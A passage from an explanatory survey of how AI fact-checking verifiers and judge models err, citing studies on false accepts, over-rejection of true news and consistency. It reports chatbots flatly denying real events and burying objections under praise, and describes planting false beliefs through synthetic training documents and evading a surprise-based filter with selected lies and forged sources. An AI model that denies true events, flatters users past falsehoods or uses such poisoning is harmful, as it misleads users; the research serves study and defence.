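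$$\text{recall} = \frac{20}{27} \approx 0.74, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{20}{20+2} \approx 0.91$$

Vera accepted 26% of the false statements and rejected 7% of the true ones. The 26% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 27 falsehoods, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 45%. People also tend to post mistakes they find absurd, so subtler falsehoods are probably under-represented.

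Vera accepted the false claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse the next day. It gave this claim 0.86 and gave 0.48 to the correction, which says that this is impossible. A solar eclipse needs a new moon and a lunar eclipse needs a full moon, about two weeks apart. Vera also accepted the claim that one can draw a diagonal in a triangle, giving it 0.80 and the correction 0.28. A diagonal joins two corners that are not neighbours, and a triangle has no such corners. Both corrections contain the word "impossible", which may have lowered their scores, since Vera handles negation poorly.

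Those two corrections are the only true statements that Vera rejected, so in the other five cases where it accepted ChatGPT's mistake, it must have accepted the correction too. This can happen because Vera scores each statement separately, and the two scores need not add up to 1. For the eclipses, they add up to 1.34.

A higher threshold would not have solved the problem. Liu and colleagues give the scores for nine of the pairs. A threshold high enough to reject the eclipse claim, above 0.86, would also have rejected at least seven of the nine corrections.

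### Misconceptions in the training text

Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA in 2022 to test models on questions that many people get wrong in the same way. Each question comes with a list of correct answers and a list of known wrong ones. *CHORD* (2026) points out that the fluent, common answer may be the wrong one. Larger models did worse at first. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) cites a 6-billion-parameter model that was 17% less truthful than one with 125 million parameters. A model that imitates its training text more closely also picks up more of the misconceptions in that text. But these were early models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

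The training text also contains corrections. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that people believed myths, such as that handwriting reveals personality or that the polygraph accurately detects lies, more than the models did. Both the myths and their refutations are easy to find online. Famous misconceptions are therefore probably no longer the main danger, and falsehoods that few people have refuted may be a greater one.

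*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models produce plausible falsehoods when they cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, so that errors in writing originate as errors in classification. If so, a verifier that learned from similar text should be worst at detecting the falsehoods that another model is likely to write.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that language models accept false answers when they judge other models. The most accurate model from each provider or family marked other models' answers by comparing them with its own, so it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. As a result, every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

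Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Suppose that two judges each err on a share $p$ of the items and that their errors have correlation $\rho$. The share of items on which both err is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two verifiers each err with probability $p = 0.08$ and their errors are independent, both err 0.6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.56$, both err 4.8% of the time, more than seven times as often. These values are close to what *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found for three frontier judges from different providers. Each judge was 91% to 93% accurate at predicting which of two responses people prefer, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

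*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the same problem as a number of independent votes. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ between their errors, that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Nine judges with a mean pairwise error correlation of $\bar{\phi} = 0.39$ are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in total. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction that wasn't there, so judges can share false alarms as well as false accepts.

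### Planting a falsehood

Researchers can also train a misconception into a model on purpose to study what makes the model accept it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this separately for 24 false facts. For each one, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false fact as true. They then trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some of the false facts were invented news from after the model's training data ended, and some were false but conceivable earlier events, such as a golfer's refusal to join a rival tour. Others were subtle technical errors (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air) or blatant ones (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

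The model adopted most of these falsehoods and defended them. It mostly kept to them when told that it had just been trained on something false, and when another model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate. It held the blatant falsehoods less firmly. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

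Slocum and colleagues tested what predicts later belief in a falsehood by giving the original model multiple-choice questions before any training and measuring the probability it assigned to the false answer. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of later belief ($r^2$ near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each falsehood's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted belief only weakly. So a model comes to believe a falsehood more easily if it already assigns it some probability, and its stated rating is a poor guide to that probability. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on 24 facts. The plausible falsehoods were also contradicted by less training text, which may partly explain why the model believed them more easily.

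How trustworthy the documents looked mattered little. Results were similar whether the claims were attributed to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody. Stating the falsehood clearly and consistently greatly increased belief, which typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Few everyday errors appear in that many documents, but a popular misconception might.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, much as Vera's final layer does. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The blatant falsehoods were again the exception. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model specifically to detect planted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed all of the invented recent news and three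 of the five earlier events. A verifier built on such a model would probably inherit many of its planted falsehoods, and the plausible ones would be the hardest to find.

Planting a fact this way takes a separate training run for each fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model once so that it treats any false fact in its prompt as something it had learned. This model came close to separately trained models on some tests and fell short on others, but its rate of belief kept rising with the number of facts used in training.

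### A wrong detail in a mostly right claim

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. The wrong name is easy to miss because the question is about the number of animals. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), early or smaller language models often made the same mistake. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls this kind of error a semantic illusion, in which a model gets a question wrong although it can answer an equivalent question that requires the same knowledge.

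Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, study a similar error in models that check claims against a document. A claim $c$ usually asserts several things, or constraints, $c_1, \dots, c_n$. A strict verifier accepts the claim only if the evidence $E$ supports all of them. A verifier that takes a shortcut looks only at the most salient constraint, $c^*$, which is the one that the evidence addresses most directly. Liu, Rao and colleagues call this salient-constraint checking. With $\models$ for "supports", the two rules are

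$$\text{strict: accept if } E \models c_i \text{ for every } i; \qquad \text{shortcut: accept if } e \models c^* \text{ for some single } e \in E$$

In an invented example, a gardener records that plant A grew 10 cm in the first week and 2 cm in the second, while plant B grew 4 cm and then 9 cm. The claim is "Plant A, which grew 10 cm in the first week, grew more than plant B over the two weeks." The 10 cm figure is in the notes, but the claim is false because plant A grew 12 cm in total and plant B grew 13 cm. Finding this out requires adding and comparing four numbers, so a verifier that relies on the shortcut accepts the claim.

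Most tests would not reveal the shortcut, because their false claims usually contain one conspicuous change, such as "Plant A grew 14 cm in the first week", which both rules reject. Liu, Rao and colleagues therefore made harder false claims from three existing test sets: NLI4CT (clinical trial reports), SciTab (tables from scientific papers) and SciVer (charts). For each true claim, GPT-5-mini laid out the facts readable directly from the source, the relationships between them and the conclusions that follow. It then altered one relationship or conclusion and left those facts unchanged. People removed claims that were ambiguous or happened to be true, which left about 200 false claims in each set.

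The middle columns of the table show how many percentage points lower each model's rejection rate was for these claims than for ordinary false ones. The last column shows coverage, the share of true claims accepted, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 71 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.4 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 80 |
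| o4-mini | 14.2 | 11.0 | 24.4 | 83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 11.7 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 65 |

The models did worse on the harder false claims in all 24 comparisons, although a single drop of 2 or 3 points could be chance with 200 claims. In the worst case, Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted 13% of the ordinary false claims about charts and 39% of the harder ones. Larger models did better but still rejected fewer of the harder claims. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims about clinical trials and 73.4% of the harder ones.

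Small drops don't necessarily mean better reasoning. The two Claude models had some of the lowest coverage in the table, and Liu, Rao and colleagues attribute these models' small drops to a general tendency to reject. The two models with the highest coverage, o4-mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash, had the largest drops. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, with low coverage and large drops.

Models might accept the harder claims because they miss the relevant facts or because they fail to combine them. To find out which, Liu, Rao and colleagues tested the models under four conditions. The first gave them only the claim and its source. The second added a list of the relevant facts, which brought no consistent improvement. The third added the relationships between the facts, which helped somewhat. The fourth added the conclusions, which brought the models close to a perfect score on clinical trials and tables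 but only restored their original performance on charts. The near-perfect scores are unsurprising, because the models only had to compare the claim with a conclusion they had been given. The second condition is more informative, because the fact that listing the facts didn't consistently help suggests that the models have difficulty combining them.

This result makes it harder to attribute the errors to a shortcut, because a model that tries to check every part of a claim but cannot combine the facts will accept the same claims as one that stops after the most prominent part. However, there is some evidence of stopping early. A judge model rated how thoroughly Gemini 3.0 Flash had checked each constraint in the harder clinical-trial claims. Gemini's reasoning averaged 91 out of 100 when it correctly rejected a claim and 65 when it wrongly accepted one.

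Stricter prompts made Gemini accept fewer false claims, but also fewer true ones. Liu, Rao and colleagues compared its usual behaviour with its behaviour under four other prompts. The most lenient and the strictest both had it break the claim into parts. Under the most lenient, it was to accept the claim unless the evidence contradicted a part, and under the strictest, only if the evidence supported every part. The prompts moved Gemini along a single trade-off curve, much as changing a threshold would. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its ordinary prompt, fell on the same curve, and Liu, Rao and colleagues conclude that model families differ in strictness rather than in reasoning ability. One curve from one model and one point from another are weak evidence for a conclusion about families. However, when the researchers tried to train a small model on such claims, it also rejected more claims of all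 kinds without reasoning better.

All these models had a source to check against, while a commonsense verifier has only what it learned in training. We can therefore only infer that the same thing happens with everyday claims, although the Moses question makes this inference reasonable. For example, a verifier that responds mostly to the claim that ice floats would accept "Ice floats on water because it is colder than the water," even though ice floats because it is less dense. Vera's training may not have discouraged this error, because many of the false statements it used were made by swapping the subject of a true one, which is an easy change to notice.

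### A missing step in an argument

An argument with a missing step doesn't establish its conclusion as written, even if the conclusion is true, and a judge that overlooks such gaps could also pass arguments for false conclusions. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to derive a conclusion from stated facts and rules. The model cited two facts, "Operational" and "Dispensers", and concluded "Controlled", but left out the rule that connects those facts to the conclusion. A formal checker rejected the step, but the judge models accepted it because, according to the paper, they supplied the missing rule themselves.

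Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four judge models worked solutions to 150 school-level arithmetic problems and asked whether the answer followed. The solutions were intact, lacked a required step, or contained an invented fact. The table shows the share of solutions each judge marked invalid.

| Judge | Intact (%) | Step deleted (%) | Fact invented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
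| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0 | 4.7 | 29.3 |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Madiraju warns against reading this as acceptance of invalid reasoning. The judges were asked whether the answer followed, not whether every step was written out, so a judge that could infer the missing step had a defensible reason to pass the solution. The test also lacked solutions with known errors, such as wrong arithmetic, which would show whether a judge ever rejects anything. Qwen2.5-3B answered "VALID" for 148 of the 150 items, so its 99% pass rate is not evidence about gaps in particular. The largest judge's results are more informative because it flagged invented facts fairly often and deleted steps hardly ever, so it did not simply approve everything.

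In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from 450 correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, then had three judges score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini still gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3, compared with a reference score of 2.2. The judges' scores fell as more steps were deleted, but not by enough. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1 with the deleted steps in view, not from people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

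In a separate test, Mittal and Arike replaced one correct step with a plausible but illogical one. The judges caught 83% to 95% of these replacements but also flagged 10% to 30% of the correct originals. The errors that o4-mini missed had a lower average density of mathematical symbols than those it caught (0.14 against 0.24). A judge can compare symbols directly with earlier steps, but it may accept a sentence in plain words just because it sounds right. Everyday claims consist almost entirely of plain words, so judges may miss more of the errors in them, but nobody has run this test outside mathematics.

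When judges err on solutions, they often accept ones they should have rejected. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 cases in which its proof verifier disagreed with GPT-5.4. The verifier was wrong in 13, and in 10 of those it had accepted a solution that lacked an important step. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best small judges were false accepts. These percentages depend on how many wrong solutions the judges saw, so they don't prove a general bias towards acceptance.

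### When nobody asks whether a statement is true

People often include a false or unsupported statement when they ask a model about something else. Madiraju added an unsupported premise to each arithmetic problem. When the model was told that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for a total in dollars, it replied that the problem gave no financial information. When it was told instead that Jones sells each item for $3, it calculated $42. The four models objected to usable premises, such as the price, 8 to 30 percentage points less often than to useless ones, such as the birthplace.

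Accepting the price is reasonable, as Madiraju acknowledges, because nothing in the problem contradicts it and nobody told the models to reject new premises. Gemma-4-E2B's behavior in a further test is harder to excuse. Madiraju changed a number partway through a chain of reasoning to one that the model could have identified as wrong from the problem itself, and the model objected only 34% of the time.

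*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) covers more realistic requests. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,685 false statements in five languages, adapted from exam questions. One prompt asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources on it or a professor asked for academic papers. Most models objected less often to the student and the professor than to the direct question, and less when the user credited the statement to a textbook than to a friend. Overall, 65.3% of the replies to students and professors contained some objection. The rest let the falsehood stand, even though a model may reject the same statement when asked about it directly.

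Many of the objections were hard to notice. Of all replies to students and professors, 29.4% mixed an objection with praise or agreement, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.1% did. Replies averaged 47 lines, of which two or three expressed the objection. Someone who checks facts using a model's ordinary replies, instead of asking for a verdict, may therefore miss the objection.

The researchers tested this on 300 speakers of English, German and Chinese, who rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. For the English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, they rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time (47% and 44%, respectively). For the Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by an indirect objection had a significant corrective effect, which the researchers had not expected.

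Starting the model's reply with "Wait a minute" made objections to false statements more frequent, and for some models in English they became as frequent as with the direct question. In some of the cases where objections increased, the models also objected to more true statements.

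## Rejecting claims that are true but unusual, new or unsourced

A verifier may reject a true statement because it sounds wrong, as "Ice sinks in pure ethanol" does. Ice has a density of about 0.92 grams per cubic centimetre and ethanol about 0.79, so the ice sinks, although it floats on water, which has a density of 1.00. The verifier may also reject a statement that became true only after the verifier was trained, such as one naming a country's new prime minister, or one it has no way to check, such as "The woman on the second floor plays the cello."

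Better knowledge or more reasoning should help a verifier with true claims that sound odd. For example, it can infer from the two densities that the ice sinks. Reasoning can't establish who took office last week or what a stranger plays, so for those claims the verifier needs newer information or a source, and it has to accept what it is given.

### Events after the end of training

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) labels claims as true or false at a stated date, because "Alice is the CEO of Company X" can be true in January 2025 and false a year later. A verifier that relies on memory in effect judges every claim as of the date its training text ends.

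*RealFactBench* (2025) measured GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy at 70.1% on claims from before 2024 and 48.7% on a later set. The two sets contain different claims, so the later ones may also have been harder. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that models can do surprisingly well on claims that postdate their advertised cutoff.

A verifier can do well by recognising familiar kinds of falsehood. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) had a model judge 800 machine-written false claims about eight events after its training cutoff and name the basis for each verdict. The model reported no reliable basis for judging 55% to 63% of the claims about four of the events, including the Paris Olympics. The share was only 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum, a subject of many older conspiracy theories. Suspicion was the right response here because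 all 800 claims were false, but the same habit could lead a model to reject a real event that resembles a rumour.

That may have happened in January 2026, when US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's answer to the magazine WIRED. ChatGPT denied both the invasion and the capture, and suggested that the user had mixed up real events that people often describe online "in dramatic or misleading ways". Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that the search service Perplexity also got the news wrong, but Claude and Google did not. The information was therefore available that morning to systems that found and accepted it.

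A personal blog post, Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, describes a chatbot that denied that Sanae Takaichi was Japan's prime minister, although she had held the office since October 2025. The chatbot took a month to accept this, and then denied Maduro's capture. These cases show that such denials happen, but not how often. Chatbots also make the opposite mistake of repeating false claims. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims, even after Full Fact had written about that material.

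### What judge models accept

*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) measured both kinds of error in one experiment. A small "student" model keeps learning from a stream of claims, some of them planted lies, and a judge model has to approve each claim before the student learns it.

The stream contained four types of claim. True new facts gave the birthplace, profession, language, instrument and sport of 120 invented people, so no model could have known them. Lies about invented people gave a wrong value for one of these attributes. Known-fact lies came from CounterFact, which pairs real facts with false substitutes. Genuine updates also came from CounterFact, but the researchers declared the substitute to be the new truth.

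There were about 3,300 claims, and about half of the true ones came with a sentence from a trusted source. The judges were phi4, with 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2, with 3 billion. The prompt told the judge to act as a strict fact-checker, said that any source given was correct, and allowed only the answers "True" and "False". The table shows the share of claims each judge accepted.

| Claim type | phi4 (%) | Llama 3.2 (%) |
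|---|---|---|
| True new fact, with source | 99 | 65 |
| True new fact, no source | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine update, with source | 30 | 40 |
| Genuine update, no source | 4 | 1 |
| Known-fact lie | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Lie about an invented person | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Both judges accepted few lies and no unsourced new facts. A typical run had about 500 true claims and 171 lies. At its error rates, phi4 would reject about 285 of the true claims and 165 of the lies, so more than 60% of its rejections would be wrong.

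The zeros are understandable, because the judges knew nothing about the invented people and could decline only by answering "False". A third judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behaved similarly in a run without updates. It approved about 2 of 170 lies and rejected about 198 of 390 true claims. The true claims it rejected were almost exactly the unsourced ones.

Rejecting sourced updates is harder to justify. phi4 accepted 99% of sourced facts about strangers, so it could use a source, but it accepted only 30% of sourced updates, where the source contradicted what it had already learned.

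### Contradiction is not falsehood

Metales and Grabenheinrich also tested a check that needs no judge. It uses the student's own beliefs from before it learned anything from the stream. A claim $c$ consists of opening words, such as "The capital of France is", and an answer. The model's surprise at the claim, $s(c)$, is the average surprisal (negative log-probability) of the answer's tokens. The prior gap compares this with the model's surprise at $\hat{y}$, the answer that the original model itself would give:

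$$g(c) = s(c) - s(\hat{y})$$

The system holds a claim back if the gap is 6 or more, which means that the tokens of the claimed answer are, on average, at least about 400 times less probable than those of the model's own answer. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.0005, the gap for "Lyon" is about 7.5, so the system holds that claim back. For an invented person's birthplace, the model might give its best guess a probability of 0.05 and the claimed city 0.01. The gap is then only 1.6, and the claim passes whether or not it is true.

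For the main student model, the gap separated known-fact lies from true new facts with an AUC of 0.83. The AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing, for lies about invented people against true new facts, and 0.53 for known-fact lies against genuine updates. The gap was about equally large for known-fact lies and updates, both of which contradict the model, and the threshold held back 77% of the lies and 75% of the updates. If the gap detected falsehood, it would usually be larger for the lies.

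Even the 0.83 is weak evidence that the model was judging the claims themselves. The model's confidence in its own answer, which doesn't depend on the claim, separated lies about known facts from true new facts just as well (0.84). Both measures mostly reflect whether the model knows something about the subject.

An AUC near 0.5 for lies against updates was almost inevitable, because the researchers drew both from the same collection of false substitutes and declared some of them true. Real updates may be easier to recognise, since a new prime minister is usually a well-known politician and a lie need not be as plausible. The result shows that contradiction alone cannot identify a lie, but it doesn't measure how well a model could separate news from rumours.

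An attacker with access to the original model can also avoid the check by submitting only lies with a gap below 6. About 23% of the known-fact lies were below this threshold. With phi4 as judge, 11.5% of those passed both the gap check and the judge, compared with 2.6% of unselected lies.

### Judges that override the reference

phi4 and Llama 3.2 are small models, so their refusal to follow a source might be a weakness that stronger judges lack. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges on a task in which following the source is the whole job. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and has to mark the candidate correct if it agrees with the reference.

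Lee and colleagues took questions from four existing sets and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible one written by GPT-5. They kept only replacements that conflicted with the judge's own belief. They then paired the original and swapped references with candidate answers that matched one or the other, giving four combinations per question. In one question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the reference and candidate answers were both Bing Russell. The candidate should have been graded correct because it matched the reference, but the judge reasoned that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked it incorrect.

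The table shows the share of grades that were correct when both the reference and the candidate were swapped, on general questions (NQ-Open) and science questions (SciQ).

| Judge | General, random swap (%) | General, plausible swap (%) | Science, random swap (%) | Science, plausible swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8 | 71.2 | 14.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 80.7 | 32.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 50.6 | 96.0 | 14.7 | 81.8 |
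| Qwen-3-30B-think | 98.2 | 99.3 | 94.4 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 |

When given the original reference and a matching candidate, every judge in the table was right at least 94% of the time, so the judges understood the task. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The loss was larger when the swapped-in name was famous, and smaller for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change, which is somewhat reassuring for news.

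Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not remove the problem, but the last two rows of the table suggest that models trained to reason before answering mostly avoid it. Across all four question sets, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points of accuracy when the reference changed. But telling GPT-4o, an older model, to reason first increased its loss on science questions with random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2 points, because it generated arguments against the reference. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points.

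The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B still sometimes graded answers from its own knowledge instead of the reference. When the reference was a random wrong answer to a science question and the candidate gave the correct one, the model marked the candidate correct about 25% of the time.

The swapped references were false, so a judge that overrode them was factually correct but failed at its task. But a judge with outdated information would also treat a genuine update as false. Phi4's 30% on sourced updates is probably a poor predictor of how well current reasoning models would do, although nobody has run the Metales and Grabenheinrich experiment on one.

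### Learning only what the judge approves

In the Metales and Grabenheinrich experiment, the judge's errors carried over to the student. Without a judge, a student that learned whatever surprised it asserted 99% to 100% of the known-fact lies. With a simulated judge of adjustable accuracy, the share of lies the student learned closely followed the share the judge approved.

With phi4 or Llama 3.2 as the judge, the student adopted only 9% of the false claims about known facts, but it also missed many true ones. It learned 19% of the genuine updates with phi4 and 23% with Llama 3.2, compared with 99% without a judge. It learned 55% of the new facts with phi4 and 38% with Llama 3.2, compared with 77% without a judge.

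The remedy was to let trusted sources bypass the judge, so the student learns any claim they state, even if the prior gap would hold it back. This raised the share of updates learned to 47% with phi4 and 46% with Llama 3.2, which is close to the limit because only half the updates have sources. Lies also fell from 23 to 9 per 1,000 learned claims with phi4, and from 21 to 5 with Llama 3.2.

No lie entered by this route, because the researchers had assumed that no lie would have a source. They dropped that assumption in runs with a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time. Planting a matching source for 10% of the known-fact lies raised the number of lies from 23 to 35 per 1,000 learned claims. Planting sources for 30% of them raised it to 65, worse than the 41 with the judge alone, and the student then believed 29% of the known-fact lies instead of 8%. When the source for 30% of the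 sourced updates was honest but still gave the old value, the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%.

This complicates the favorable result for GPT-5. A judge that accepts Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy because the reference supports it is working correctly, but it would presumably accept a planted source just as readily. A judge that resists sources is less likely to be misled by bad ones, but more likely to reject true claims backed by good ones. Which effect matters more depends on how hard the sources are to forge.

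### The missing third verdict

A judge limited to "True" and "False" has to use one of those words for claims it knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, define three cases instead. Let $K$ be what the model learned in training, $\phi$ a statement, $\neg\phi$ its negation, and $\zeta$ and $\xi$ two thresholds. Then

$$\text{true if } P(\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta; \qquad \text{false if } P(\neg\phi \mid K) \ge \xi; \qquad \text{neither if both fall short}$$

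"Neither" here means that the model has too little evidence to support either statement, even though the woman on the second floor either plays the cello or doesn't. A single plausibility score can't express this well, because 0.5 could mean balanced evidence or no evidence.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the "neither" class they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." When asked to choose a label, the models tended to overuse one. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

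Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested probes. Those trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified statements about the invented cities as true or false, even with a procedure that let them abstain. Their own probe learned "true", "false" and "neither" as separate classes and examined every token of the statement instead of only the last. It outperformed both the two-way probes and asking the model directly. The models therefore contain a usable signal for "neither" that doesn't reliably show up in their answers. But the signal might partly reflect strange-looking names, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented entities may not represent ordinary ignorance.

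Judges sometimes choose a side even when they can answer that the evidence conflicts or is insufficient. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) let judges answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence gathered by people. On 150 claims labeled as having conflicting evidence, the judges chose a side 21% (Mistral Small 4), 29% (GPT-5.6 Terra), 30% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 48% (gpt-oss-120b) of the time. On the 35 claims labeled as having insufficient evidence, they did so 9% to 29% of the time. Choosing a side can produce either a false accept or a false reject.

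The prompt had explained the "conflicting" verdict in detail, with three examples. With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly described the four options, the judges took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

The judges had often detected the conflict in the evidence. Xu showed each judge the same evidence again in a new conversation and asked whether it contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Xu excluded the other two judges from this comparison because they often failed to identify conflicts they had reported earlier. One possible explanation for why judges take a side anyway, which Xu takes from Kalai and colleagues, is that ordinary accuracy tests give credit for a lucky guess but none for expressing uncertainty.

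Making the judges list the evidence for and against before deciding reduced the error in three of the four judges. But GPT-5.6 Terra then called one-sided evidence conflicting 20% of the time, up from 9%. All these rates also depend on the collection's labels, which are uncertain. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims for Xu and did not agree on any that should count as conflicting.

A third verdict, "cannot tell", would probably have removed many of the false rejects in the Metales and Grabenheinrich experiment, although they did not test it. It would not have raised coverage, because the verifier still would not have accepted those true claims, and someone else would have to settle them.

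### When strictness is worth its cost

Metales and Grabenheinrich defend a strict setting on the grounds that holding back a true claim only delays it, while learning a lie corrupts the model. The argument depends on three costs: $L$ for accepting a lie, $R$ for rejecting a truth, and $D$ for deferring a claim to someone who can settle it. If a claim has probability $p$ of being true, accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, rejecting it $pR$, and deferring it $D$. Deferral is the cheapest choice when

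$$\frac{D}{R} < p < 1 - \frac{D}{L}$$

This is a version of a rule that Chow published in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Suppose the penalties are $L = 10$ for accepting a false claim, $R = 4$ for rejecting a true one and $D = 1$ for deferring. The verifier should then reject claims whose probability of being true is below 0.25, accept those above 0.9 and defer the rest. If it could not defer, it should reject everything below about 0.71, including many claims that are more likely true than not. Strictness is therefore reasonable when accepting false claims does a lot of harm, and it leads to far fewer rejections of true claims when the verifier can defer.

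This defence fails if deferred claims are never reviewed. Even with the evidence route, about 180 claims per run were waiting for review, and Metales and Grabenheinrich did not measure the cost of reviewing them. With the costs above, deferring is not worthwhile for any claim if $D$ exceeds about 2.9.

It also fails when the verifier's rejection is presented to the user as fact. ChatGPT falsely told the user that Maduro had not been captured, rather than holding back the news until it could check.

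A model that rejects an update also keeps its old belief. If training taught it something false, the prior gap makes the error harder to correct. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) does not count it as reliable fact-checking when a model keeps its earlier belief about an event after its cutoff, because that belief is outdated or was never there.

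Rejecting a true new claim does the most harm when people act on the old information. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) uses changed facts, including revisions to US drug labels, to test models with search. If a verifier rejects a new safety warning or holds it for review, the old advice stays in place until the warning is accepted.

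## Errors caused by wording and by the training data

A verifier can have all the knowledge it needs to judge a claim and still get it wrong because of how someone phrased it. Some of these errors are detectable even without knowing whether the claim is true. Two sentences that mean the same thing should get the same score. A statement $x$ and its negation $\neg x$ can't both be true or both be false, so if the scores are probabilities they should add up to 1:

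$$s(x) + s(\neg x) = 1$$

Some pairs of statements can't both be true but could both be false, such as "a cube has six faces" and "a cube has eight faces". Their scores should add up to at most 1.

### Testing Vera for consistency

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Vera is not very robust to paraphrase or negation, but they give no measurements. The nine pairs of scores they published from their ChatGPT test include no paraphrases, so we can use them only to check how Vera handles opposites. Vera passes on "70 is a smaller number than 58" (0.14) and the same sentence with "larger" (0.85). It fails on the eclipses, where it gave the false claim 0.86 and its negation 0.48. It also fails on the cube, where its scores of 0.46 for eight faces and 0.70 for six add up to 1.16, even though the two claims can't both be true.

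An inconsistency puts a minimum on the verifier's error. Let $y$ be 1 if $x$ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$|s(x) - y| + |s(\neg x) - (1-y)| \;\ge\; |s(x) + s(\neg x) - 1|$$

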